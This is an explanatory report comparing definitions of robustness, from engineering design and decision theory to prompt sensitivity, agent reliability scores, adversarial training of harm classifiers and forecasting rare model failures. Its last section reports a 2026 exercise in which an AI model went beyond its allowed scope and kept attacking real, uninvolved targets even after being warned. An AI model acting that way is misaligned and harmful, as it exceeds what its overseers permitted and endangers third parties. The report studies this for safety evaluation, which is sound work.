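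Machine-learning researchers often define the set of conditions mathematically, as every change to an input up to some size ε. A computer can search such a set, but it includes changes that no camera would produce and leaves out real conditions such as fog. Systems engineers usually list operating conditions such as rain and glare. These are real hazards, but somebody has to think of each one, and "fog" can mean anything from a thin mist to near-zero visibility. Statisticians attach probabilities to the conditions, which lets them give little weight to very unlikely combinations, but they need data to estimate those probabilities.

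### Accidental errors and deliberate attacks

An adversarial test can measure the distance from an input to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. Some researchers have proposed this distance as a general score for the robustness of a single prediction. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) argue that the distance is not necessarily valid when errors arise by accident, for example from sensor noise. They prefer the probability that the prediction stays the same under the errors an application is likely to produce.

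An example shows why the two scores differ. Suppose a model classifies a machine as safe only if its temperature and pressure are both below their limits, and each reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 unit.

| Machine | Below temperature limit by | Below pressure limit by | Distance to nearest changed answer | Chance that errors change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
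| 1 | 1 unit | Far more | 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 1 unit | 1 unit | 1 | 29% |
| 3 | 1.39 units | 1.39 units | 1.39 | 16% |

Machines 1 and 2 have the same distance, but errors in either reading can change the answer for machine 2. Machine 3 has a greater distance than machine 1 but the same chance of a changed answer. The distance also doesn't depend on how large the errors are in each direction. Halving the error of machine 1's thermometer would reduce the chance of a changed answer from 16% to about 2% but leave the distance at 1.

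Scher and Trügler compared the scores on two small standard datasets and found that the scores ranked some predictions in a different order. They also tested a neural network that uses ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria is below 10 kilometres. The weather data include ten alternative versions of each hour, which gave a realistic estimate of the errors. Many of the predictions were almost certain to stay the same and none was more likely than not to change, which the adversarial distances could not have shown.

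Their score measures a form of insensitivity, because it treats a stable wrong answer as robust. It also depends on an expert's model of the likely errors. Scher and Trügler concede too much when they say that their random sampling fails for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. The precision of an estimated probability depends on the number of samples, not on the number of dimensions. With 10,000 samples, testers can estimate a 5% chance of change to within about half a percentage point, even for an image. Describing realistic errors in an image and finding rare failures are much harder.

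Rare failures are the main reason to search as an adversary would. If one error in a million changes the answer, 10,000 random samples have only a 1% chance of including such an error. A program that keeps moving the input towards a failure may find one much sooner. Engineers use such searches even where they expect no attacker. *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (Crespo, Stanford and Alexandrov, 2025), a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, points out that a design that withstands the worst perturbation in a set withstands all the others. One well-chosen perturbation can therefore replace many random ones.

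These positions are compatible, because an engineer can limit the set to realistic conditions and still search it adversarially. For the airport model, the engineer would look for the most damaging weather errors that are plausible given the data. This search could prove that a failure is possible, but the engineer would need sampling or knowledge of the weather to estimate how often to expect it.

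### Budgets for things that go wrong together

Adding a condition to the set can never improve the best result a designer can guarantee, and it often makes that result worse. The workshop with the uncertain machine hours, for example, gave up $7,000 for a plan that would always fit the available hours. Bertsimas and Sim (2001) named this loss in the title of their paper, *The Price of Robustness*, and looked for a way to reduce it.

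The most cautious approach is to assume that every uncertain parameter takes its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim instead set a budget, Γ, for the number that do. The plan has to work whichever Γ parameters take their worst values, while the others keep their nominal ones.

Suppose a repair shop has 24 machine hours and earns $1,000 per job. A job normally takes 4 hours but may take 6. If the shop accepts k jobs, the plan must satisfy

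4k + 2 × min(Γ, k) ≤ 24

The last column of the table assumes that each job has a 10% chance of taking 6 hours, independently of the others.

| Budget Γ | Jobs accepted | Earnings | Price of robustness | Chance of running out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | $6,000 | $0 | 47% |
| 1 or 2 | 5 | $5,000 | $1,000 | 0.9% |
| 3 or more | 4 | $4,000 | $2,000 | 0% |

Giving up one job removes nearly all the risk. Giving up a second removes the remaining 0.9% risk, which is worthwhile on average only if running out of time would cost the shop more than about $117,000. If the jobs had different possible overruns, the constraint would use the Γ largest overruns.

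The budget helps more in larger problems. If n parameters have independent errors that are as likely to be high as low, the chance that a plan with budget Γ breaks its constraint is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). With 200 parameters, a budget of 43 keeps that chance below 1%, so the designer doesn't have to plan for all 200 being wrong at once. Poss (2013) extended the method to more general budgets and measured how much they reduced the performance lost to robustness in route planning and network design.

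This calculation assumes that jobs overrun independently. Suppose instead that a bad batch of parts arrives 10% of the time and makes every job take 6 hours. Each job still has a 10% chance of overrunning, but the plan with five jobs now runs out of time in 10% of cases instead of 0.9%. Only the plan with four jobs always finishes on time. A small budget is therefore reasonable for unrelated faults, but not for faults with a common cause.

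### Four regions and five wings

Crespo and colleagues measured how much caution reduces performance in a simple geometric problem. The task was to enclose a set of data points in the smallest possible region inside one circle and outside another. A smaller area counted as better performance, and a point outside the region counted as a failure.

Crespo and colleagues designed four regions from the same 500 points. Two could leave out 25 points, which the design program chose. Two also had to allow for measurement error, by enclosing at least 95% of the shifted copies of each point they covered. They then tested all four regions on 20,000 new points. In the last column, a point fails if more than 5% of its shifted copies fall outside the region.

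| Region | Points it could leave out | Allows for measurement error? | Area | Failures among new points | Failures with measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | No | 22.26 | 8.76% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 25 | Yes | 34.01 | 5.41% | 8.34% |
| 3 | None | No | 77.68 | 1.60% | 3.09% |
| 4 | None | Yes | 91.36 | 0.90% | 1.64% |

Among these regions, the larger the area, the fewer the failures. Region 4 is four times as large as region 1 and fails about a tenth as often. A few points account for most of the area, since leaving out 25 of the 500 shrinks the region by 71%, from 77.68 to 22.26.

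This is weak evidence about engineering in general, because a region that must enclose more points is usually larger. The same paper's aircraft wing designs are more informative. A wing failed if it fluttered (vibrated unstably) or its stress was too high. The score combines mass and drag, and lower is better. Each wing was tested under 10,000 simulated conditions.

| Wing | Conditions used in design | Average score | Failures |
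|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One central condition | 3.12 | 67.3% |
| 2 | 50 conditions, ignoring mass and drag | 3.81 | 0% |
| 3 | The same 50, with the lowest score that met the requirements | 3.25 | 1.60% |
| 4 | As wing 3, plus 4 adversarial perturbations | 3.31 | 0.38% |
| 5 | As wing 3, plus 17 conditions in which wing 4 narrowly failed | 3.28 | 0% |

The two rankings are not opposites here, because wing 5 scores better than wings 2 and 4 without failing more often than either. Compared with wing 1, eliminating the observed failures made the score 22% worse in wing 2 but only 5% worse in wing 5. The loss in score from making a wing robust therefore depends on how well the designer searches for alternatives, as well as on the conditions. Wing 5's result may look slightly better than it should, because its 17 extra conditions came from testing an earlier wing. A fresh set of conditions would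 be a fairer test.

### Limits on failures and averages of the worst cases

A designer who finds the strict worst case too expensive can limit the probability of failure instead, or limit the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Engineers call these a chance constraint and conditional value at risk. For a loss h, a threshold t and a permitted probability p, the requirements are:

- Chance constraint: the probability that h > t is at most p.
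- Conditional value at risk: the average of h over the worst share p of cases is at most t.

The pedestrian detectors show how the measures differ. The last column describes a version of C that misses every pedestrian in fog.

| Measure | A | B | C | C, blind in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst miss rate | 12% | 8% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of time above the 10% threshold | 100% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Average miss rate in the worst 5% of the time | 12% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 21.6% |
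| Average miss rate in the worst 1% of the time | 12% | 8% | 20% | 100% |

C meets a 5% chance constraint, and the blind version would too, because the constraint limits how often the detector exceeds the threshold but not by how much. Averaging over the worst 5% of the time distinguishes the two and ranks C ahead of B. With a tail shorter than 4%, B ranks ahead of C. This measure ranges from the ordinary average, when the tail includes everything, toward the strict worst case as the tail shrinks. McPhail and colleagues accordingly treat the choice of scenarios as a reflection of the decision-maker's risk aversion.

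The wings show that the difference matters outside invented examples. Wing 4 fluttered in 0.37% of conditions, compared with 0.92% for wing 3, but when it did flutter, it broke the requirement by eight times as much on average. Its expected violation, which is frequency multiplied by severity, was therefore about three times as large, although an engineer who compared only failure rates would consider wing 4 an improvement.

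Assigning probabilities to conditions doesn't settle which ones to include. Crespo and colleagues warn that designs can be highly sensitive to the assumed distribution or the assumed worst-case set, and that a bad choice may lead to very poor performance in practice. Distributionally robust methods protect against errors in the distribution, but a small dataset requires a wide range of candidate distributions, and the resulting design may again be too cautious. A chance constraint is most useful where conditions vary naturally and records are plentiful. The strict worst case is the better standard where an attacker chooses the condition or where even one failure would be unacceptable.

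### How many trials a low failure rate requires

Wings 2 and 5 passed all 10,000 tests, but their failure rates could still be 1 in 10,000 or higher. A wing with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 37% chance of passing every test.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, testers need enough trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

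n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 in 10,000, the required number of trials without a failure is 29,956, or about 30,000. A rule of thumb is 3/p, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials and a limit of 1 in a million needs about 3 million. If one failure occurs, the requirement for 1 in 10,000 rises to about 47,000 trials. With no failures, 10,000 trials support only a limit of about 3 in 10,000.

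A team can often run 30,000 trials in simulation but may not be able to run that many physically. If each physical trial took an hour, they would take nearly three and a half years of continuous testing. Setting a separate limit for each of five kinds of weather would require 30,000 trials in each kind. Fog is present only 1% of the time in the invented example, so a team that waited for it would need to run about 3 million trials to collect 30,000 foggy ones.

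The trials must also be independent and representative of real use. Thirty thousand images of one foggy street on one morning are closer to one trial than to thirty thousand. Adversarial searches don't count towards the total, because they don't sample conditions at random. Crespo and colleagues note that statistical guarantees that rely on random sampling no longer hold when designers add hand-picked conditions to the training set, as they did for wing 5. A thorough programme therefore needs searches to find failures and separate random trials to estimate how often they happen.

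### Info-gap and the surroundings of one estimate

Info-gap theory measures how wrong an estimate can be before a design no longer meets its threshold, which requires neither probabilities nor a fixed set of conditions. Its best-known critic, the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, argues in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010) that this measure of robustness is a simple case of Wald's maximin rule, equivalent to an older measure called the radius of stability. That older measure describes what happens around one nominal value. On his web page *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory*, he objects that info-gap's supporters apply it where the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast and nobody knows the likelihoods.

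Suppose engineers estimate that a river's peak flow will be 100 cubic metres a second, but it could be anything from 0 to 500. Barrier L works for flows from 70 to 130 and fails at all others. Barrier M fails only at flows between 115 and 120, which make its gate vibrate. Starting from 100, L tolerates an error of 30 and M an error of only 15, so an info-gap analysis ranks L first. Yet M works across 99% of the range and L across only 12%, so a flow of 200 would defeat L but not M.

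Defenders of info-gap reply that the estimate is the best one available, so it is useful to know how wrong it can be. *Voodoo Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, another of Sniedovich's pages, rejects this as an excuse, arguing that the best available estimate may still be bad and that an analysis built on it will be no better.

Sniedovich is right that the method searches near the estimate, but this matters only when the estimate is poor. A builder who has measured the load on a beam has good reason to examine nearby loads first. For the river, engineers could repeat the calculation from several estimates. Starting from 200, M tolerates an error of 80 and L fails at once. If the ranking changes with the starting point, as it does here, the engineers should not rely on any single estimate to rank the options.

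Comparing 12% with 99% across the whole range means treating every flow between 0 and 500 as equally important, although nobody has given a reason to do so.

### Robust satisficing

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine this problem in Robust Decision Making, a related approach that RAND Corporation researchers developed for long-term policy. They explicitly leave info-gap aside. Analysts using the RAND approach simulate policies in many possible futures and look for a policy that does reasonably well in a wide range of them. In an early example, they compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate. Mogensen and Thorstad call the underlying rule robust satisficing.

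A policy that is optimal under our best guess of the probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't exclude. Mogensen and Thorstad extend this criticism of relying on a best guess to rules based only on the extremes, including worst-case rules. Suppose two tax policies do about equally well if markets work perfectly and about equally badly if they fail completely, but one does much better in between. A worst-case rule may be indifferent between them, or may favor the other policy because it does slightly better in the worst case.

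A rule that favours success in more futures needs a way to count futures. Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that this brings back the probabilities the analysts wanted to avoid, because giving every future the same weight works like assuming that all are equally likely. They consider the reply that the method can instead count sets of probabilities, none of which has to be correct. They think this reply is possible but not clearly persuasive. It also doesn't apply to counting futures themselves, because exactly one future will happen.

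The share of conditions a system passes can also depend on the choice of scale. Suppose a detector passes if visibility is at least 100 metres, and the set runs from 50 to 200 metres. If the set is divided into equal steps of visibility, the detector passes in two thirds of it. Fog density is roughly the inverse of visibility, and if the set is divided into equal steps of density, the detector passes in one third. The choice of scale affects only claims about "most" conditions, because a single failure refutes a strict worst-case claim on either scale.

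Another concern is that satisficing may permit an option that is worse than another in every future. In the heated room, generator J started faster than G in both remaining conditions, but both generators met the hospital's limit. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that the rule can be a necessary condition for a good choice, leaving the decision-maker to reject such options on other grounds.

They then ask why anyone should look for options that are good enough in many futures rather than best in many futures, and they answer with an analogy to voting. Suppose 40% of voters want a tax alone and 60% want a tax combined with a subsidy. If the ballot offers two versions of the combination, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax alone wins. If people can vote for every option they find acceptable, supporters of the combination can vote for both versions instead of splitting. Treating each set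 of probabilities as a voter gives a similar reason to count how often a policy is acceptable rather than how often it is best.

This argument works only if the threshold is fixed. RAND's analysts often define "good enough" by regret, which depends on the other options. Detector B's largest regret is 4 points, so it passes if the limit is 5. Adding a detector that misses 2% of pedestrians in fog and 30% in all other conditions raises B's regret in fog to 6 points, so B fails, even though nobody would buy the new detector. Under a fixed limit of 10% missed pedestrians, B passes with or without the new detector.

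The RAND researchers defend regret because decision-makers don't want to look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give this reason less weight, especially for catastrophes. If no available policy could have prevented the climate from becoming unable to support life, regret would be zero, but the outcome would still be catastrophic. They don't reach a final verdict on robust satisficing, because other voting methods might do better without any threshold. Their argument still favours a fixed threshold over regret when the aim is to avoid an outcome that is unacceptable in itself.

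### Conditions nobody listed

A worst-case claim covers only the conditions in its set. Engineers can extend it to nearby conditions using a limit on how much performance changes as conditions change, but only if they know enough about the system, such as the physics of a beam, to expect the limit to hold there.

Some prior knowledge is unavoidable. Hüser (2005), in *Robustness – a Challenge also for the 21st Century*, reports a mathematical result that, for problems with finitely many possibilities, no solution is more robust than any other without prior knowledge. For example, if two designs pass every listed condition, neither has an advantage on an unlisted one when every combination of passing and failing there is equally likely. Hüser also describes systems that are "robust, yet fragile", which withstand the disturbances they evolved or were built for but are vulnerable to others. Passing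 many tests is therefore not enough to show that a design will cope with an untested condition.

Designers can still make the list more complete. In the final step of Robust Decision Making, as Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, analysts search the full range of assumptions for cases in which the recommended policy fails, then use these cases to revise the policies or the set of futures. This can uncover combinations that nobody had considered, but only among variables already in the model, so the search would miss an ash cloud if the model didn't include volcanic ash.

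An estimate of how often unlisted conditions occur helps readers judge how well a test result reflects the overall failure rate. Suppose trials show that a car fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips in listed conditions, but 1 trip in 1,000 involves an unlisted condition. If the car failed on all those trips, its overall failure rate could be about 11 in 10,000. Further tests in the listed conditions would hardly reduce that figure.

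Random trials in real use have the advantage that they can include conditions nobody has named. If something unexpected happens on 1 trip in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 independent trips has a 95% chance of including it at least once. But the sample can't include conditions that arise after the trials end, such as a new type of vehicle on the road.

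## What each definition measures in language models and agents

People can word the same question in many ways, so a language model has to work with differently worded requests (prompts). An agent, which is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, also has to handle tool failures and random variation between attempts. Insensitivity tests measure how much the results vary across these conditions, and worst-case tests measure how bad the results get.

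### The spread of scores across prompts

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied changes that should make no difference, such as putting the word "Passage" in capitals or changing the punctuation after it. For each of 53 tasks they drew ten formats at random, measured a model's accuracy with each one, and calculated

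spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

The median spread in accuracy between the best and worst of the ten equivalent formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. Testing more formats could have widened these spreads but not narrowed them. They persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, and training to follow instructions.

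The format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points in another format.

Spread measures insensitivity. Sclar and colleagues recommended publishing the full range of accuracies, and readers can use the lowest to judge worst-case performance.

### How much of the spread comes from the scoring

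Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Many tests compare the probabilities a model gives to the options A, B, C and D, or search its reply for specific wording, so a right answer in an unexpected form can be marked wrong. Hua and colleagues instead asked a second language model whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

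The effect was large for Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, on a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge. Across 12 versions of the instructions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which must be a slip, because 12 scores with so small a standard deviation can't differ by more than about 2.5 points.)

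Rankings also became steadier. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings from different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. But on GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

Human annotators also checked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12. For the other 27%, and for 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions, the prompt decided whether the model was right. Hua and colleagues conclude that the prompt has minimal influence on correctness. That fairly describes the averages, which stay stable when gains and losses cancel out, but the prompt can still decide whether someone who asks only one question gets a right answer.

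The older scoring can also be right for some products. If a hospital's software looks for a letter at the start of the model's reply, the hospital's system fails when the model gives a correct answer in another form.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a wider range of changes. The table shows the largest fall in accuracy each type of change caused, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

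| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Fluent paraphrases of the question barely lowered these models' scores, except for GPT-5's, which fits Hua and colleagues' results. Typos lowered every model's score by more than 6 points. GPT-5 would probably have done better with more time to reason. Llama 3.1 70B's drop on paraphrases was zero, but its range was 2.37 points because some paraphrases raised its score.

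A single type of change to the prompts altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases. A buyer whose customers make many typos therefore can't rely on a ranking from clean prompts to choose the best model.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

variance of Y = variance between questions + average variance within a question

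Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in every wording and the other 40 correctly in half of the wordings. Its average accuracy is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance within questions is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, so wording accounts for 63% of the total. The highest share among the models in the study was about half. Some of it may be due to chance, because each model answered each version only once.

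The share of variance due to wording is a poor indicator of how good a model is. Suppose a model takes a 100-question test, answering 98 questions correctly in every wording and the other two correctly in half the wordings. It is 99% accurate, yet wording accounts for 51% of its variance. A model that answers the same 50 questions correctly in every wording and always gets the rest wrong is only 50% accurate, but wording accounts for none of its variance.

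### The worst of several wordings

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, scored models by their worst result across different wordings of the same request. They wrote ten paraphrases of each user request, checked by hand that they were fluent and had the same meaning, and gave all eleven versions to each model. GPT-4 Turbo estimated the probability that each reply was better than a reference reply it had also written. The worst-prompt score is the lowest of the eleven results for each request, averaged over all requests.

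| Model | Average | Worst prompt | Best prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 15.27% | 4.42% | 36.60% | 32.18 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 19.96% | 5.44% | 39.88% | 34.44 |
| Llama 2 7B | 19.52% | 5.42% | 43.54% | 38.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.82% | 4.22% | 45.26% | 41.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.18% | 9.38% | 54.86% | 45.48 |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.97% | 4.83% | 52.05% | 47.22 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 31.04% | 8.73% | 62.38% | 53.65 |

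The two definitions favour different models here. Gemma 2B has the smallest gap but the second-lowest worst-prompt score, while Gemma 7B has the largest gap and the second-highest score. The gap and the worst-prompt score rank only 8 of the 21 pairs of models (38%) in the same order. This is partly because a weak model's score has less room to fall. All seven models score below 50% on their worst prompts, so a buyer who needed at least an even match with the reference model would reject them all.

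*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, found that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable. Cao and colleagues found that larger models had higher averages but were generally less stable. These findings are compatible because the first compares prompts and the second compares models. A company could therefore choose a stable prompt for whichever model it uses, but it can't choose its customers' wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) notes that even models trained to follow instructions do worse with unfamiliar valid phrasings.

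The bad wordings differ from model to model, so developers can't collect one list of them to train against. Even the three Llama models shared the same worst wording on only about 2% of requests. Testers have to search for each model's worst wordings separately, as they do with adversarial images.

Chance failures can also lower a worst-prompt score, even when the wording has no effect. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success with any wording. If it were tested once with each of eleven wordings, it would fail at least once 69% of the time, and its worst-prompt score would be 31%. Testers can separate chance from sensitivity to wording by running each wording several times.

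### Success on every attempt

Chance failures matter in their own right when an agent has to do a job many times. Researchers write pass^k for the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of success, then

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on eight attempts in a row. To have a 90% chance of the same result, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of attempts.

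A similar-looking measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of the k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test eight versions of a program automatically and keep one that works, but not an airline whose agent issues refunds, which can't try eight refunds and keep the correct one.

Independence between failures is a strong assumption. These invented agents illustrate the case where failures fall on the same tasks every time. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of attempts at a task that succeed. A task's value is 1 if every attempt ends the same way and 0 if half of them succeed.

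| Agent | One attempt | At least one of eight | All eight | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | Almost 100% | 43% | 0.64 |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, always fails on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Always fails | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The second agent is easier to work with, since its owner can learn which tasks to give to a person. Outcome consistency is a form of insensitivity, so the third agent also gets a perfect score on it. Pass^k is closer to the worst-case definition, since a task counts as passed only if all k attempts succeed. A larger k makes the measure stricter, so a report should give k along with the score.

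### Four parts of agent reliability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton. They divide reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety.

They measure robustness with three ratios, one each for tool faults, changes to the format of the tools and data, and paraphrased instructions:

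robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1

The maximum keeps an agent from gaining credit when a change happens to help it. Otherwise, the score measures insensitivity, so an agent with low accuracy can still score high.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Agents using these models attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times under unchanged conditions and also with five paraphrases of the instructions. In the fault tests, tools had a 20% chance of failing.

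Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with a moderate rise on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Most scores were near the maximum when tools failed or formats changed, but several agents still had trouble with paraphrased instructions. Many agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs differ more because these models have more ways to approach a task.

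These results come from one arrangement of prompts and tools per benchmark, and a single airline task makes up almost 4% of its benchmark. They support the claim that accuracy and consistency can improve at different rates more strongly than the claim that any particular model is unreliable.

The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. The separate safety score is

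safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

Violations, such as an unauthorised change to a booking or a wrong charge, have a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a severe violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor violation on 4%. The separate safety score is therefore still an average, and a buyer worried about disasters also needs the frequency of severe violations. However, Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint.

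They also point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. This is the mission-level view. If a person reviews the agent's work and catches nine out of ten mistakes, only 1% of tasks end in an undetected error, compared with 10% without the reviewer, even though the agent's measured robustness is the same in both cases.

### Training against catastrophic failure

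Most failures of language models are tolerable, and a developer who tries to eliminate all of them may waste effort on harmless ones. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a powerful system will sometimes make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but that training should concentrate on ensuring it never fails catastrophically. He was most concerned about systems applying their intelligence to a goal that nobody intended.

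In the notation h(x, ξ) ≤ t, the loss h is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, including an ordinary error, and the threshold t is 0. During training, an adversary, which can be a person or another model, searches for situations that would make the system do something catastrophic. An overseer judges whether the system's response to each situation would be a catastrophe. The developer then trains the system on the failures, and the adversary searches again.

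The weak point is the search for failures, which may be too slow. Christiano gave a hypothetical example in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years. Users all over the world might come across the 30th much sooner. He therefore also proposed mathematical proofs of safe behaviour and methods for looking inside a model, so that developers could recognise a dangerous tendency before finding a situation that triggers it. Proofs require a precise definition of a catastrophe, which nobody has. Critics doubted that any of these methods could give developers good reason to believe they had found every serious failure.

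Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the adversarial method on a small scale in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022). The paper distinguishes low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and average performance is what matters, from high-stakes settings, where developers have to avoid the worst failures. In the experiment, a language model continued short pieces of fiction, and any continuation in which someone got hurt represented a catastrophe.

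In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler explains that one model wrote continuations and a second model, a classifier, checked them. The system kept drawing new continuations until the classifier accepted one. The model that wrote the text was not retrained. The classifier can therefore be very cautious. If it rejects 90% of continuations, the system needs ten draws on average, which takes more computing time, but the user still gets a story.

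People then searched for injurious continuations that the classifier would accept, and some of them used a tool that suggested changes to the text. Training the classifier on the examples they found roughly doubled the time they needed to find another, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text. People could still find a failure in less than an hour, so the method is far from guaranteeing that the classifier will reject every injurious continuation.

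### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer can also ask how likely a rare failure is once millions of people use a model. Showing directly that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, describes a way to forecast rare failures from far fewer trials.

For each query in a test set, the method estimates the probability that the model would respond with the unwanted behaviour, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability. It can do this even when the probability is much too small for testers to observe the behaviour by sampling. For a particular piece of text, they can calculate the probability by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word or part of a word.

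The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. As the number of queries n grows, the highest elicitation probability p tends to follow

−log p = c / nᵃ

where the developer estimates c and a from the highest probabilities in the test set. Every tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −log p by the same fraction.

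Suppose the highest probability is typically one in a billion among 100 queries and one in a million among 1,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has gone from 9 to 6, a factor of two thirds. Continuing the pattern gives:

| Queries | Highest probability of the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
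| 100,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The testers would almost certainly never see the behaviour if they ran each of the 1,000 queries once. Among a million queries, however, they should expect one that triggers it once in 60 attempts, and someone who sent that query 60 times would have a better than 60% chance of triggering it. The highest probability therefore describes the worst condition, and the developer still has to choose an acceptable limit for it.

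In Jones and colleagues' experiments, such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test set contained. The forecasts depend on the test queries resembling those of real users, so a new attack method could make a forecast far too low. The developer can reduce this problem by tracking the highest probability while people use the model and intervening before it reaches the threshold. A separate search for queries that raise the probability, as in adversarial training, doesn't need typical test queries, but it may miss dangerous queries.

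### A warning that did not change behaviour

Unchanged behaviour is sometimes itself the fault. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a real software project. AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

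AISI's researchers later replayed the situation in simulation. They gave the model a summary of its actions so far, edited to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The edit did not lower the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

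A test that compares behaviour before and after an edit would record no change and count the model as insensitive. But unlike a typo or a paraphrase, this edit contains a reason to stop. The model's response resembles the excessive invariance of image classifiers that keep their answer after the right answer has changed. A worst-case test gives a more useful result, since an attack on an uninvolved person is unacceptable with or without the warning. Testers who also want to measure sensitivity need some edits that should change the agent's behaviour and some that should not, with a separate score for each kind.

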